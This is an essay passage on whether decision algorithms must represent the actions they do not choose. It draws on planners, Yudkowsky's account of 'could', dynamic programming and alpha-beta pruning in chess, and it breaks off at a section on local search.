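# Search-and-execute models of decision-making: must an algorithm represent the outputs it does not choose?

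## What it means for an algorithm to choose

In search-and-execute models of decision-making, an agent first works out what would follow from several possible actions, then performs the one whose consequences it ranks highest. Planning programs and chess engines do this literally, and economists and political scientists describe people in much the same way. Researchers disagree about how widely these models apply, because many systems act well without visibly listing options. Such systems may lack something that deciding requires, or listing options may be only one way to decide.

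In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2009) describes an agent in a simulated world with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The agent works out what each move would lead to, assigns positive utility to the fruit and negative utility to the fall, and goes right.

Written as a program, this is a *decision algorithm*, a procedure that takes in information about a situation and returns an action. Here, the information is which side the fruit is on. The program provisionally sets its move to left, computes that the agent ends up at the foot of the cliff, and records a score of, say, −10. It then sets the move to right, computes that the agent reaches the fruit, and records +1. It returns the move with the higher score, right, which is its *output*. Left and right are both *candidate outputs*, actions that the algorithm evaluates before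 it returns one. Left is also a *counterfactual output*, an action that the algorithm does not return but evaluates as if it did. *Search* means generating and evaluating candidates to select one.

A second program has a single line: if the fruit is on the right, return right; otherwise return left. It never computes a fall, but it has the same *policy* as the first program. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, regardless of how a procedure computes it. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell the two programs apart.

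The second case still involves the fall in two ways. First, a model of the agent and its surroundings can include it. Such a model might have two layouts (fruit right, fruit left) and three positions (on the ledge, at the fruit, at the foot of the cliff), which makes six states. These form the *state space*, the set of states that the model can describe, whether or not any procedure visits them. Second, whoever wrote the one-line rule presumably thought about the cliff while writing it. That thinking took place before *run time*, the moment of decision, as learning does for a trained system and natural selection does for an animal.

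### One output, two moves considered

Both programs are deterministic, so they always return the same move on the same input, and a reader with the code can work out beforehand that the move will be *right*. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) raises the general problem of what "would happen" if a deterministic procedure, which will select exactly one action, selected another. This looks worse than an ordinary counterfactual about rain yesterday, which is at least logically possible, because supposing that this code returns *left* on this input contradicts the code.

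Much of the puzzle goes away once one looks at what the searching program actually computes. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote the process down in a logical notation for actions and their effects. In the version that McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, gives, a function $Result(a, s)$ stands for the situation that follows when action $a$ occurs in situation $s$. It has a value for every available action and leaves open which action occurs, so a theory built on it branches. A second function closes the branching again:

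$$Choose(a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if the agent prefers } Result(a_1, s) \text{ to } Result(a_2, s) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The procedure is deterministic. It uses a branching theory to calculate which action to return. McCarthy adds that the values of $Result$ the agent computes are elements of a simplified space used for deciding, not full states of the world. The fall off the cliff can therefore exist as a value in the program's memory even though the situation on the ledge has only one future. The program has no information about its own code, so supposing that it goes left doesn't contradict anything it has stored.

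Drescher makes the same point with arithmetic. The sum of a list of numbers is the same whether or not anyone adds them up, but adding machines still add. He also observes that the agent's reasoning about the leftward move has a causal role, since computing that the move would lead to a fall prevents the fall.

People also report not knowing what they will decide until they have decided, which can happen even if the outcome was never open. The physicist Seth Lloyd proved in *A Turing Test for Free Will* that predicting the result of one's own decision process is strictly harder computationally than going through the process, whether or not the underlying physics is deterministic.

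Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and decision theory, argues in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) that a decision algorithm cannot produce an output without first extrapolating the consequences of several outputs, all but one of them counterfactual. On this view, "I could go left" is a statement about that computation. It means that the agent's algorithm treats going left as an available action and that the agent would go left if it preferred the results. In a comment on the post that year, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that clever algorithms list very few of the possibilities that people still regard as open. An account of what an agent could do therefore needs a state space that does not depend on the algorithm searching it.

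### Five senses of "representing an alternative"

Whether an algorithm must represent the actions it does not take depends heavily on what "represent" means. The word has at least five senses, and a system can represent an action in some of them but not in others.

The most demanding is *enumeration*, in which the algorithm evaluates every complete alternative separately. The first fruit-and-cliff program does this. So does the usual chess program, as McCarthy (2000) describes it in an earlier essay on free will for robots. It lists the available moves, scores each one, and plays the move with the highest score. Enumerating two moves takes little computation, but the number of alternatives doubles with each additional two-way choice. An agent that takes ten steps along a winding ledge, going left or right each time, has 1,024 complete routes to evaluate. With thirty steps, it has more than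 a billion.

An algorithm can instead *compare partial or local alternatives*. On the ten-step ledge, it might start from some route, change a single step, keep the change if the route improves, and go on to the next step. One pass takes ten comparisons. The algorithm considers steps that it will not take, but nearly all of the 1,024 routes never appear in the computation. Reasonable people could already disagree about whether those missing routes count as represented.

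*Stored scores* contain even less information about the action not chosen. A table might hold −10 for "fruit right, go left" and +1 for "fruit right, go right". At run time the program reads the two numbers and returns the action with the larger one. Both actions have an entry, so the program represents the alternative in some sense, but it contains nothing about falling. If someone fills in the chasm and leaves a larger heap of fruit there, a program that searches with a *world model* (stored information that predicts what follows from a given action in a given state) will go left as soon as someone corrects the model. The program that uses the table will keep going right until some further process revises the scores.

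A system may also hold *information about consequences that an outside examiner could recover*, whether or not the system ever computes with it in that form. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed result of this kind. It treats an agent purely as a policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. The goals can be sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or either-or combinations of such sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every such goal its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. The examiner gives the agent either-or goals whose two halves are incompatible and observes which half it pursues, since a competent agent's choice is evidence about which half is more likely to succeed.

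It may help to picture a slippery ledge, where a step to the right reaches the fruit only some of the time. An examiner could offer the agent a choice between reaching the fruit at least $k$ times in $n$ tries and reaching it fewer than $k$ times, and then vary $k$. The point at which the agent switches sides gives away roughly how slippery the ledge is. Richens and colleagues prove that, for $n > 1$, this sort of questioning yields an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$ in the environment, with

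$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability one half and an agent that handles 51 sub-goals perfectly, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to about 0.14. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it fully, that its transition probabilities stay fixed, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the full-observation requirement and extends the result to less general agents.

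The theorem holds for any policy that meets the competence condition, regardless of architecture, so it applies to an astronomically large lookup table as well as to a planner. The information is in the mapping from goals to actions. The theorem does not establish whether anything evaluates a counterfactual output at run time.

Finally, the alternatives may exist *only in an observer's description*. The one-line program never processes the leftward move on this input, but an observer who knows that the agent's controls permit it can truthfully say that the agent could have gone left. *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (McAllester, 2005) defines options this way for chess. It holds that "the computer could move pawn to king four" is true so long as "could" means that the move is legal. A reader objected that a thrown rock would then have options, since it might have gone in various directions.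 The objection has force against the definition by legal moves, but McAllester's chess program, unlike a rock, also works out the consequences of individual moves.

### Three questions about the same program

People who argue about whether deciding requires alternatives are often answering different questions, and the fruit-and-cliff programs pull the questions apart.

An algorithm needs very little to produce an output. A program consisting of the single instruction "return right" produces one, and it represents no alternative in any of the first four senses.

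What an algorithm needs to produce a *good* output is a harder question, and the answer depends on the range of situations and goals it must handle. "Return right" works very well until someone moves the fruit, and the one-line rule handles both layouts but not a third. Drescher argues that an agent which correctly anticipates the results of its possible actions will achieve its goals better than one that acts at random, or one that does nothing in particular because the future is settled anyway. That is surely right, but those are weak alternatives. A well-made rule is a more important comparison, because it anticipates nothing at run time and does just as well in this tiny world. In a later paper, McCarthy makes the stronger claim, without proving it, that robots will have to identify and reason about their choices once they get beyond what rules linking situations to actions can achieve.

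Richens and colleagues prove a weaker claim, that competence across many multi-step goals requires recoverable information about consequences. They also show that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach with its very next action, no non-trivial bound on the transition probabilities can be derived from its policy. So even this weaker requirement comes from having many goals and long horizons, and it may not apply to a system with a narrow job.

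What counts as choosing is partly a matter of definition. For McCarthy, it depends on the internal structure of the process. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up each position in a table can play exactly the same moves as one that compares the consequences of possible moves, but on his account only the second has what he calls simple deterministic free will. He thinks a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly probably doesn't have it, and neither does a person who has practiced until they respond automatically instead of deliberating.

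In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) argues that a system has free will if understanding and predicting its behaviour requires describing it as an agent with goals and beliefs, alternative possibilities, and control over its actions. The agent may evaluate its options slowly and deliberately or quickly and instinctively, so a practised expert can still qualify. The one-line program presumably fails, because anyone can predict it perfectly by reading the line. An enormous table is a harder case, because an observer might well be unable to understand its behaviour without describing it in terms of goals and options. The table would then seem to meet List's criterion, although it fails McCarthy's.

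McCarthy thought his criterion could be tested experimentally, at least on animals. He proposed giving an ape a lever that moves left or right and pushes a prize off the corresponding side of a shelf. The prize then bounces through six adjustable baffles, which have 64 possible settings, and ends up with either the ape or a rival. If an ape that had trained on 32 of the settings handled the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it was predicting the bounces. That conclusion seems fair, but the test is weaker evidence that the ape compares alternatives. The ape could predict the prize's path for a leftward push only, then move the lever left if that path leads to itself and right if it doesn't. It would pass after working out the outcome of only one action, and whenever that outcome was good, it would never have considered an action it did not take.

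## A planning program that marks states as reachable

Yudkowsky builds his argument on a planner, one of the simplest programs in artificial intelligence. It takes a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that turn one state into another, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In *forward chaining*, the planner works outward from the start and records each state it finds a way to reach, until the goal is among them.

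Suppose a driver in San Jose wants to get to Berkeley. The planner's map has six towns and five two-way roads: San Jose–San Francisco, San Jose–Santa Cruz, San Francisco–Berkeley, Santa Cruz–Monterey and Monterey–Big Sur. A state is the town the car is in, and an action is driving along one road. The program follows the template in LaValle's *General Forward Search* (2020) and keeps a queue of towns whose roads it has not yet tried. At each step it takes the town that has been in the queue longest. If that town is the goal, the program stops. Otherwise it marks every road out of the town as an available action, without further test, and marks the town at the end of each road as "reachable", unless that town already has the mark. With each new mark it stores the town whose road led there.

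| Step | Town taken from the queue | Newly marked "reachable" | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Jose | San Francisco and Santa Cruz, both from San Jose | San Francisco, Santa Cruz |
| 2 | San Francisco | Berkeley, from San Francisco | Santa Cruz, Berkeley |
| 3 | Santa Cruz | Monterey, from Santa Cruz | Berkeley, Monterey |
| 4 | Berkeley | nothing, because this is the goal | Monterey |

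The program then follows the stored towns back from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose. The plan is this route in reverse. Before the car has moved, the program has worked out where the Santa Cruz road and the next road beyond it lead, although the car will take neither.

Kvarnström's lecture slides *The Forward State Space* (2019) describe each node in such a search as "I know how to reach the state". The mark therefore records how far the search has got, which can differ from how far the roads on the map lead. Big Sur has no mark in the table, although two more roads beyond Santa Cruz lead there. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a planner with formally verified search guidance, defines a state as reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from the initial state. Big Sur is reachable by that definition, whether or not any search gets that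 far.

If the search runs until there are no states left to explore, the program marks exactly the states that meet the definition of reachable. If the driver had asked for Honolulu, the program would have marked all six towns, emptied its queue and reported failure. LaValle, in *Searching for Feasible Plans*, points out that a search on a finite map can correctly declare that no plan exists because it visits every reachable state. A program can also mark too many states. Some planners first build a compact summary called a planning graph, which overestimates the set of states the agent can reach, as *Logic-Based Planning Methods*, a section of LaValle's textbook, explains.

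### From the mark to the word "could"

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, which he posted on 14 June 2008, Yudkowsky set out to explain "could" without using "can", "possible" or any of their synonyms. His argument comes to roughly this:

1. A planning algorithm marks its basic actions as reachable, and passes the mark on from each reachable state to whatever reliably follows from it.
2. To choose an action, an algorithm must suppose that it takes each of many possible actions and extrapolate the consequences.
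3. Nobody can write a decision algorithm that works by directly outputting the only action it can possibly output, so skipping the extrapolation is not a way to save computing power.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot produce an output without extrapolating the consequences of many different outputs, all but one of them counterfactual.
5. The algorithm cannot know which output is the factual one until it has finished running.
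6. Human brains run a planning algorithm by instinct, and the sense that "I could do that" is what the reachable mark feels like from the inside.
7. "I could do X if I wanted to" can therefore be true of someone whom the laws of physics will never allow to want X.

Yudkowsky's example of the final step is a man he calls NonSuicidalGuy, standing at the edge of a cliff. The man could jump, because jumping is one of his basic actions, but it is impossible that he will hit the ground, because his brain will never choose to jump. Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could" from the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which means that a heart attack has a small probability, not that the speaker could have one whenever they wanted to.

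The list contains two arguments. Premises 1, 5 and 6 explain what people mean by "could" and lead to the conclusion about the man on the cliff. Premises 2 to 4 make a claim about every algorithm that chooses. The explanation of "could" would hold even if that claim were false.

### What the planner supports

The map example is good evidence for the explanation of "could". "The driver could go to Santa Cruz" corresponds to a mark and a stored route in the computer. A deterministic program put the mark there, and a reader of the code can be certain that the car will go to San Francisco instead. One such process is enough to give "could" a meaning that is compatible with determinism.

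The claim that nobody can write an algorithm that directly outputs its only possible output is much weaker. If the driver always starts in San Jose and always wants to go to Berkeley, a programmer can replace the planner with the instruction "drive to San Francisco", which saves computing power at run time. Yudkowsky presumably had in mind algorithms that receive the map and the goal as inputs, since he describes the algorithm as matching consequences to a goal. No fixed instruction would work for those, but this only shows that the output must depend on the map and the goal. An algorithm might meet that requirement without extrapolating the consequences of several outputs.

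Backward chaining, which Yudkowsky describes in the same post, does this on the same map. The program starts at Berkeley, looks for towns with a road into it, and finds only San Francisco. It then looks for towns with a road into San Francisco and finds San Jose, where the car is. It returns the same plan as before without considering Santa Cruz, so the only action out of San Jose that it considers is the one it returns.

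Backward chaining has practical limits. In *Forward Planning*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth explain that a goal usually fits a great many states, which makes searching backward through states impractical in non-trivial domains. And on a map with several roads into Berkeley, the program would follow some that turn out to be useless. Still, Yudkowsky concludes that an algorithm *cannot* produce an output without extrapolating many, and one small counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. He partly acknowledges the problem in brackets, noting that not all planning processes work by forward chaining, but the conclusion just after the brackets makes no exception for the other processes.

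The post contains another example that fits badly with the conclusion. A player has to cover one of three boards, each with 24 open cells, using 12 dominoes. The player could just try out arrangements, but a better approach is to colour the cells alternately grey and yellow, so that every domino must cover one cell of each colour. Only one board has equal numbers of the two colours, so the player can discard the other two without trying any arrangements on them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that planning algorithms were poor at ruling out large classes of states in this way.

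*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) describes heuristic search as the dominant approach in planning. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, and the search uses that estimate to decide which states to look at next. One of the test problems in Pereira and colleagues has a worker who walks along a one-way path towards a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners that can each tighten only one nut. The heuristic counts the usable spanners the worker is carrying and those still ahead. If there are fewer spanners than nuts left to tighten, it treats the state as a dead end, and the search drops the state without trying any of the sequences of steps and pickups that could follow.

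Programs like this still search, because they generate the successors of every state they expand. Gestrin and Seipp also mention generalised plans and policies, which are programs that solve families of tasks quickly and often without search, but only work on tasks with simple strategies. Current practice is decent evidence that search is very useful when tasks vary a lot, but not that every chooser must search.

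The claim that an algorithm cannot know its output before it finishes holds up better, but it needs qualifying. After step 2 in the table, the stored links already run from Berkeley back to San Jose, and steps 3 and 4 don't change them. So the plan is in memory well before the program reports it, though it can't be there before the program has carried out the steps that determine it.

The essay *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, whose author published it without endorsing it, argues for a more ambitious version of the claim by contradiction. Suppose a subroutine could tell any decision algorithm its own output in advance. Someone could then write an algorithm that calls the subroutine and returns a different action, which would make the subroutine wrong. No such subroutine can therefore work for all algorithms. The essay allows for exceptions, since some algorithms just return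 the answer of a subroutine that settles their choice, and a reader added that one can prove in advance how many particular algorithms behave. The proof rules out a universal method of self-prediction, but it does not show that no chooser ever knows its choice early.

The planner is not evidence about whether human brains work like this. A day after the first post, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a more specific account of the feeling in *The Ultimate Source*. People feel free when they believe they can carry out each of several actions without interference, do not yet know which one they will take, and are still judging the consequences. On this account, people should not feel free in a jail cell, or when one option is so compelling that they never felt uncertain. The account also suggests an answer to a commenter, Doly, who had asked why thinking hard feels different from walking home on autopilot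 if the brain runs an algorithm in both cases. Someone walking home on autopilot isn't uncertain about where they will turn.

### Does "reachable" smuggle in possibility?

A commenter named Joseph Knecht raised two objections under *Possibility and Could-ness*. The first concerned the phrase "if I wanted". Knecht argued that if determinism is true, he could no more have wanted something else than 1 could have equalled 2. A conditional statement with an impossible "if" clause is trivially true, so "I would reach X if I wanted" is no more informative than "I would reach X if 1 = 2". Yudkowsky answered that the only difference is that everyone can see at once that 1 does not equal 2, whereas people don't know which of their decisions is the determined one until they have made it.

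That reply is a larger concession than necessary. The planner looks up on its map where the Santa Cruz road leads, and a different map would give a different answer. It has nothing to look up if it supposes that 1 = 2. Supposing that the car goes to Santa Cruz also doesn't contradict anything on the map. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, made the related point that one can coherently imagine someone just like Knecht except that he doesn't want to rescue children from burning orphanages.

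Knecht's other objection was that "reachable" means "able to be reached". Yudkowsky had promised to explain possibility without using the concept, and Knecht argued that this word reintroduced it. Yudkowsky proposed replacing the word with "fizzbin". The program labels every action fizzbin, then gives the same label to the reliable consequence of any fizzbin state. If the goal gets the label, the program outputs the fizzbin actions that lead to it.

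Yudkowsky added that the program works out the consequences by performing surgery on a causal model. Because the model consists of separable parts, the program can set one variable, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and compute the variables that depend on it. On the map, the program sets "road taken" to the Santa Cruz road, regardless of which road it will choose, and reads off the town. All but one of the situations the program computes will never exist.

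Knecht still objected that the rules made it possible to label some states "fizzbin" and impossible to label others that way, so the explanation would have to rest on some more basic sense of possibility. Tarleton replied that there are only the states that the program labels and the states that it doesn't.

Richard Hollerith, another commenter, made what seems to me the most persuasive comparison in the thread, though he put it as a question. He pointed to a passage that explains whole numbers through a shepherd's pebbles. Yudkowsky also gave a version in the thread, in which someone follows a rule of adding a pebble to a bucket when a sheep leaves the fold and removing one when a sheep returns, and checks whether the bucket is empty. Knecht accepted this as a valid explanation of number that does not presuppose number. He then had little reason to reject the labelling rule, which describes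 a procedure in the same way.

Yudkowsky is right about the circularity. The program in the table ran without any concept of possibility, and it would return the same plan if its label were a random string. Part of Knecht's complaint still holds, however, because labels can be wrong. A commenter called Cyan noted that people sometimes label a physically impossible state as reachable, and that many accidents happen as a result. If the map shows a direct road from San Jose to Berkeley that a flood has washed away, the program will wrongly mark Berkeley as reachable by that road. The mark is wrong because a car that tried the road would not get through, and nothing in the program supplies that fact. So the labelling procedure explains what it is to *regard* an option as open, but the accuracy of the label depends on causal facts that the surgery takes for granted. The remaining problem is smaller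 than Knecht claimed, because it concerns whether a car can use the road rather than whether the driver is free, and anyone can check that by sending another car.

### McCarthy and Drescher on choice as computation

McCarthy had already described much the same mechanism, with a branching theory of results and a deterministic rule that picks among them. His smallest example is "greedy John", who has two actions. $A_1$ would leave him with \$2 million and $A_2$ with \$1 million, and John prefers any situation in which he is richer. Adding the rule that an agent does whatever $Choose$ returns, one can deduce

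$$Occurs(Does(John, A_1), S_0)$$

which states that John does $A_1$ in the starting situation $S_0$.

McCarthy's account is narrower than Yudkowsky's because it explains what choosing is without claiming that every action must result from choice. He thinks that much human action and almost all animal action responds directly to the situation, and that almost no computer programs compare consequences. In his sense, blinking to protect an eye involves no choice, but a person does choose when they weigh the risk of a scratched eye against the advantages and decide whether to push through some bushes.

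McCarthy also considers a variant in which the agent ranks the actions themselves, not the situations they lead to. Such an agent would compare alternatives without predicting their results. He doubts that the variant is worth much, because he can't see how to represent common-sense preferences between actions except as preferences between their results. A table of stored scores does represent preferences between actions, although some earlier process has to compute the scores.

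McCarthy also noticed that people often discard the obviously bad actions before comparing the rest, and then use "can" only for those that are left. This is why people say, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't, because...". In the planner's terms, "could" applies to every action on the list, and "can" only to those left after pruning.

Drescher also treats choice as a computation. He expects designers to build it into agents, and evolution to favour creatures that have it, because it is useful. This argument doesn't rule out other ways of acting. Most of his 2009 talk is about what "would be the case if" means, a question that the map planner makes look easy. He says he has no formal theory of it. He mentions proposals by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but warns that neither is necessarily the right one for making choices. The surgery in Yudkowsky's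 reply comes from Pearl's work on causal models.

Drescher's first example assumes a deterministic universe. A state of that universe has property P if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand will be up a billion years later. If he raises his right hand now, the universe had property P a billion years ago. Raising it does not change or cause anything in the past, but he argues that he has as much choice about P as he has about his hand. Surgery on a causal model gives a different answer. It sets "hand up" without changing any earlier state, so the past is the same whichever action the agent considers.

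The difference affects behaviour in Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds \$1,000. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put \$1 million in the opaque box only if the simulated agent took that box alone. By causal surgery, taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Drescher reasons that if he were to take only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there, so he takes only that box. Two agents could therefore list the same options and value money equally, yet act differently because they compute the consequences differently. The rule for working out what "would" follow from each option can matter as much as considering the options.

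### Why build an agent that considers alternatives?

In 2009 Anna Salamon, who was working on decision theory with AI design in mind, asked what these computations are good for. She defined a *could/would/should algorithm* as one that lists the actions it "could" take, assigns each the payoff it "would" bring, and takes the action with the highest payoff. The forward planner is close to this if reaching Berkeley counts as the only payoff. Salamon pointed out that rivers, thermostats and evolution change the world in particular ways without such a list, and that more powerful agents might conceivably do without one too. She divided her question into four parts.

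She began with how common these algorithms are. People, some other animals, game-playing programs and scheduling software all have roughly this structure, which suggests that it is useful.

Next, she rejected the explanation most people would give, that an agent faces several real options and gets the best one by thinking hard. An algorithm that examines alternatives is a deterministic physical system and goes through one sequence of movements like any other, so we still need to explain why it should do better than a deterministic system with a different design. Part of the answer may lie in how the planner handles a new goal. If the driver wants to go to Monterey instead, the same program returns the route through Santa Cruz, while the fixed instruction "drive to San Francisco" is useless. But backward chaining handles the new goal equally well, and on the Berkeley trip it never considered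 a second way out of San Jose. On this map, at least, the advantage comes from using the map and the goal at run time, and listing alternative actions is one way to do that.

Salamon's third point was that her definition allows any made-up payoffs. The "woulds" that people use when they think about a chess move presumably have some property that makes them helpful, but she did not know what it was or how to build an algorithm to compute it. For the planner, a first approximation is that the map should agree with what happens to cars on the roads. A planner with an invented map would go through the same steps but send the driver somewhere else. Newcomb's problem shows that this approximation is incomplete, because people who agree on every physical detail of the boxes still disagree about what would follow from taking one of them.

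Her last puzzle, which Soares and Fallenstein later raised, was how to suppose that a deterministic agent takes an action it certainly won't take. The agent needs a reading of "if" that doesn't lead it to predict a breach of the laws of physics. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even the proponents of one decision theory that relies on such suppositions admit they lack a full account of them. The map planner avoids this difficulty because its map doesn't include the planner, but an agent whose world model includes its own program can't avoid it so easily.

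## Algorithms that find the best option without listing the options

Aaronson posted his objection on 14 June 2008, the day Yudkowsky's post appeared. He started from Yudkowsky's concession that an algorithm may never list many things people regard as possible. Aaronson's example was jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. He added that an algorithm with even a little cleverness, such as local search or dynamic programming, lists hardly any possibilities. If "possible" means "visited by the algorithm", what an agent could do depends on its algorithm's efficiency, and a slow program has more possibilities than a fast one that solves the same problem. Aaronson proposed using a state space that does not depend on the search.

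Yudkowsky's wording invites this. *Possibility and Could-ness* describes could-ness as what it feels like "to have found a chain of actions" that leads to a state, and most people don't find the chain with the clown suit until someone mentions it. Yudkowsky answered several other commenters in the thread but doesn't seem to have replied to Aaronson directly.

Aaronson was addressing the meaning of "could", but his examples also bear on Yudkowsky's other claim, that no algorithm can produce an output without extrapolating the consequences of several possible outputs. A defender of that claim could reply that clever algorithms still compare alternatives, only smaller ones. Whether the reply works depends on the algorithm.

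### Ten billion routes and 920 roads

Suppose a delivery driver must get from a depot to a destination through ten stages, each with ten towns. Roads run from the depot to every town in the first stage, from each town to every town in the next stage, and from every town in the last stage to the destination. The driver earns a known fee for each road taken and wants the route with the highest total. With a choice of ten towns at each stage, there are $10^{10}$ routes, or ten billion.

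Adding up every route is what Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, calls the classical approach. He objects that it demands too much information, because a driver who knows which road to take now doesn't yet need to know the later ones. His alternative rests on the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. Let $V(x)$ be the most that the driver can still earn from town $x$, and $r(x,y)$ the fee for the road from $x$ to $y$. Then

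$$V(x) = \max_{y}\,\big[\,r(x,y) + V(y)\,\big], \qquad V(\text{destination}) = 0$$

The program starts at the destination and works backwards, so it has already computed each $V(y)$ by the time it needs it. In the table, L is a town in stage 8, M and N are in stage 9, and P and Q are in stage 10. The roads from P and Q to the destination pay 40 and 25. To keep the table short, we assume the other towns in these stages always pay less.

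| Road | Fee | Most the driver can earn afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M to P | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| M to Q | 50 | 25 | **75** |
| N to P | 45 | 40 | **85** |
| N to Q | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| L to M | 30 | 75 | **105** |
| L to N | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The program stores 75 for M, 85 for N and 105 for L, along with the next town for each. It never adds up the route L–M–P, which would total 90, because it discarded the road from M to P before it got to L.

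On the full map the program evaluates 10 roads out of the depot, 900 between stages and 10 into the destination, 920 in total. With twenty stages the number of roads rises to 1,920, but the number of routes rises to $10^{20}$. A computer that adds up a million routes per second would need just under three hours to go through every route on the ten-stage map and about three million years on the twenty-stage one. Computer scientists call the growth in roads polynomial and the growth in routes exponential, and Aaronson put his question in those terms.

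The defender's reply holds here. The $\max$ in the recursion compares alternatives, and the program computes it at the depot and at each of the 90 towns in the first nine stages, 91 places in all. The best route uses 11 roads, so the program extrapolates what would follow from 909 roads the driver never takes. If the output is only the first road, Yudkowsky's claim holds in full, because the program works out the consequences of all ten roads out of the depot and returns one.

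If the output is the whole route, the claim holds for very few of the alternatives. The program computes the totals of only ten complete routes, the best one through each town in the first stage. It could also run the recursion forwards, storing the most that the driver can earn on the way to each town. It would evaluate the same 920 roads and return the same route, but the ten complete routes it totalled would be the best ones through each town in the last stage. So if the driver could take only the routes whose totals the program computes, the driver's options would depend on which direction the programmer chose to run a loop. I find this more damaging than the comparison of fast and slow programs, since these two are equally fast.

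Yudkowsky has a partial defence, because his planner labels states, not routes, as "reachable". Dynamic programming visits every town on this map, so the labels would cover everywhere the driver could go. This defence does not work for algorithms that skip states.

### Chess moves that need only one refutation

A chess program that uses *minimax* looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the final positions, and works back to the current one. It takes the highest score among the available moves on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. A chess position offers about 35 moves on average, according to *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986), so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means scoring about $35^4 = 1{,}500{,}625$ final positions.

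*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has found that one move guarantees it a score of 3. It starts on another move and finds a reply that holds it to 2. The opponent's other replies could make this second move worse for the program but not better, so it is worth at most 2 and the program can drop it:

$$\max\big(3,\ \min(2,\ \ldots)\big) = 3$$

The dots stand for replies that the program never examines. In *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, Baudet (1977) uses the same two numbers to explain why the omitted scores cannot affect the result. In his example with two moves per position and a look-ahead of four moves, alpha-beta examines 8 of the 16 final positions and returns the same value as full minimax.

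The saving is greatest if the program happens to try the best move first in every position. Marsland reports the count for that case, which Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, proved. With $W$ moves per position and a look-ahead of $D$, the number of final positions examined is

$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets round $D/2$ up in the first term and down in the second. For 35 moves and a look-ahead of four, the formula gives $1{,}225 + 1{,}225 - 1 = 2{,}449$, about one six-hundredth of the full number.

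One term counts the positions the program must check to establish that its best move is worth *at least* some score. It needs only one good move of its own at each turn, but it has to check that move against all 35 replies, which takes $1 \times 35 \times 1 \times 35$ positions. The other term counts the positions needed to establish that no move does better. For this the program has to go through all 35 of its own moves at each turn, but it needs only one good reply to refute each, which takes $35 \times 1 \times 35 \times 1$ positions. The formula subtracts one because one position belongs to both groups.

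The second group shows that the defender's reply also holds for alpha-beta. The program considers each of its 35 available moves and works out at least part of what would follow. It often doesn't calculate exactly how bad a rejected move is. When it drops a move after finding one strong reply by the opponent, it has only an upper limit on the move's score, which is enough to choose.

For Aaronson's purposes, though, alpha-beta is a better example than the delivery map. In the best case, the program skips more than 99.8 per cent of the final positions, although legal moves lead to all of them and a spectator would say that the game could have reached them. The number it visits depends on the order in which it tries moves, and with the worst order it can visit them all. If only the visited positions were possible, a program that tried moves in a bad order would have more possible futures than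 one that tried them in a good order, even if both played the same move.

In positions where a single move is enough to stop the search, strong game-playing programs usually try such a move first. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how often this happened in tournament-quality programs for checkers, Othello and chess. Where the program had searched deeply, the rate was more than 90 to 95 per cent. Near the end of the look-ahead, it fell to about 90 per cent for checkers and chess and 75 per cent for Othello.

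These programs also use a technique from dynamic programming. In chess, playing moves A, B and C often leads to the same position as playing C, B and A, so a program can store the result and reuse it. Plaat and colleagues found that, at a depth of nine, reusing results cut the smallest sufficient chess search to about a quarter of its size. They also argue that the usual best-case figures are too high, because a program stops at the first refutation it finds even though another might have taken less work. So even programs close to the accepted minimum were examining more positions than necessary.

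Some chess programs go further and discard unpromising moves without proving anything about them. Marsland describes one method that keeps only the $N$ moves that look best in each position. The defender's reply is weaker here, because the program drops some legal moves without extrapolating their consequences. Marsland considers such methods unreliable because they can discard the key move.

### Looking only at the neighbours

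*Local search* improves a complete solution through small changes, as on the ten-step ledge. On the delivery map, two routes might count as neighbours if they differ in only one town. Each route then has 90 neighbours, because the driver can replace any of its ten towns with any of nine others. The program switches to a neighbour that pays more, and repeats this until no neighbour pays more than the current route.

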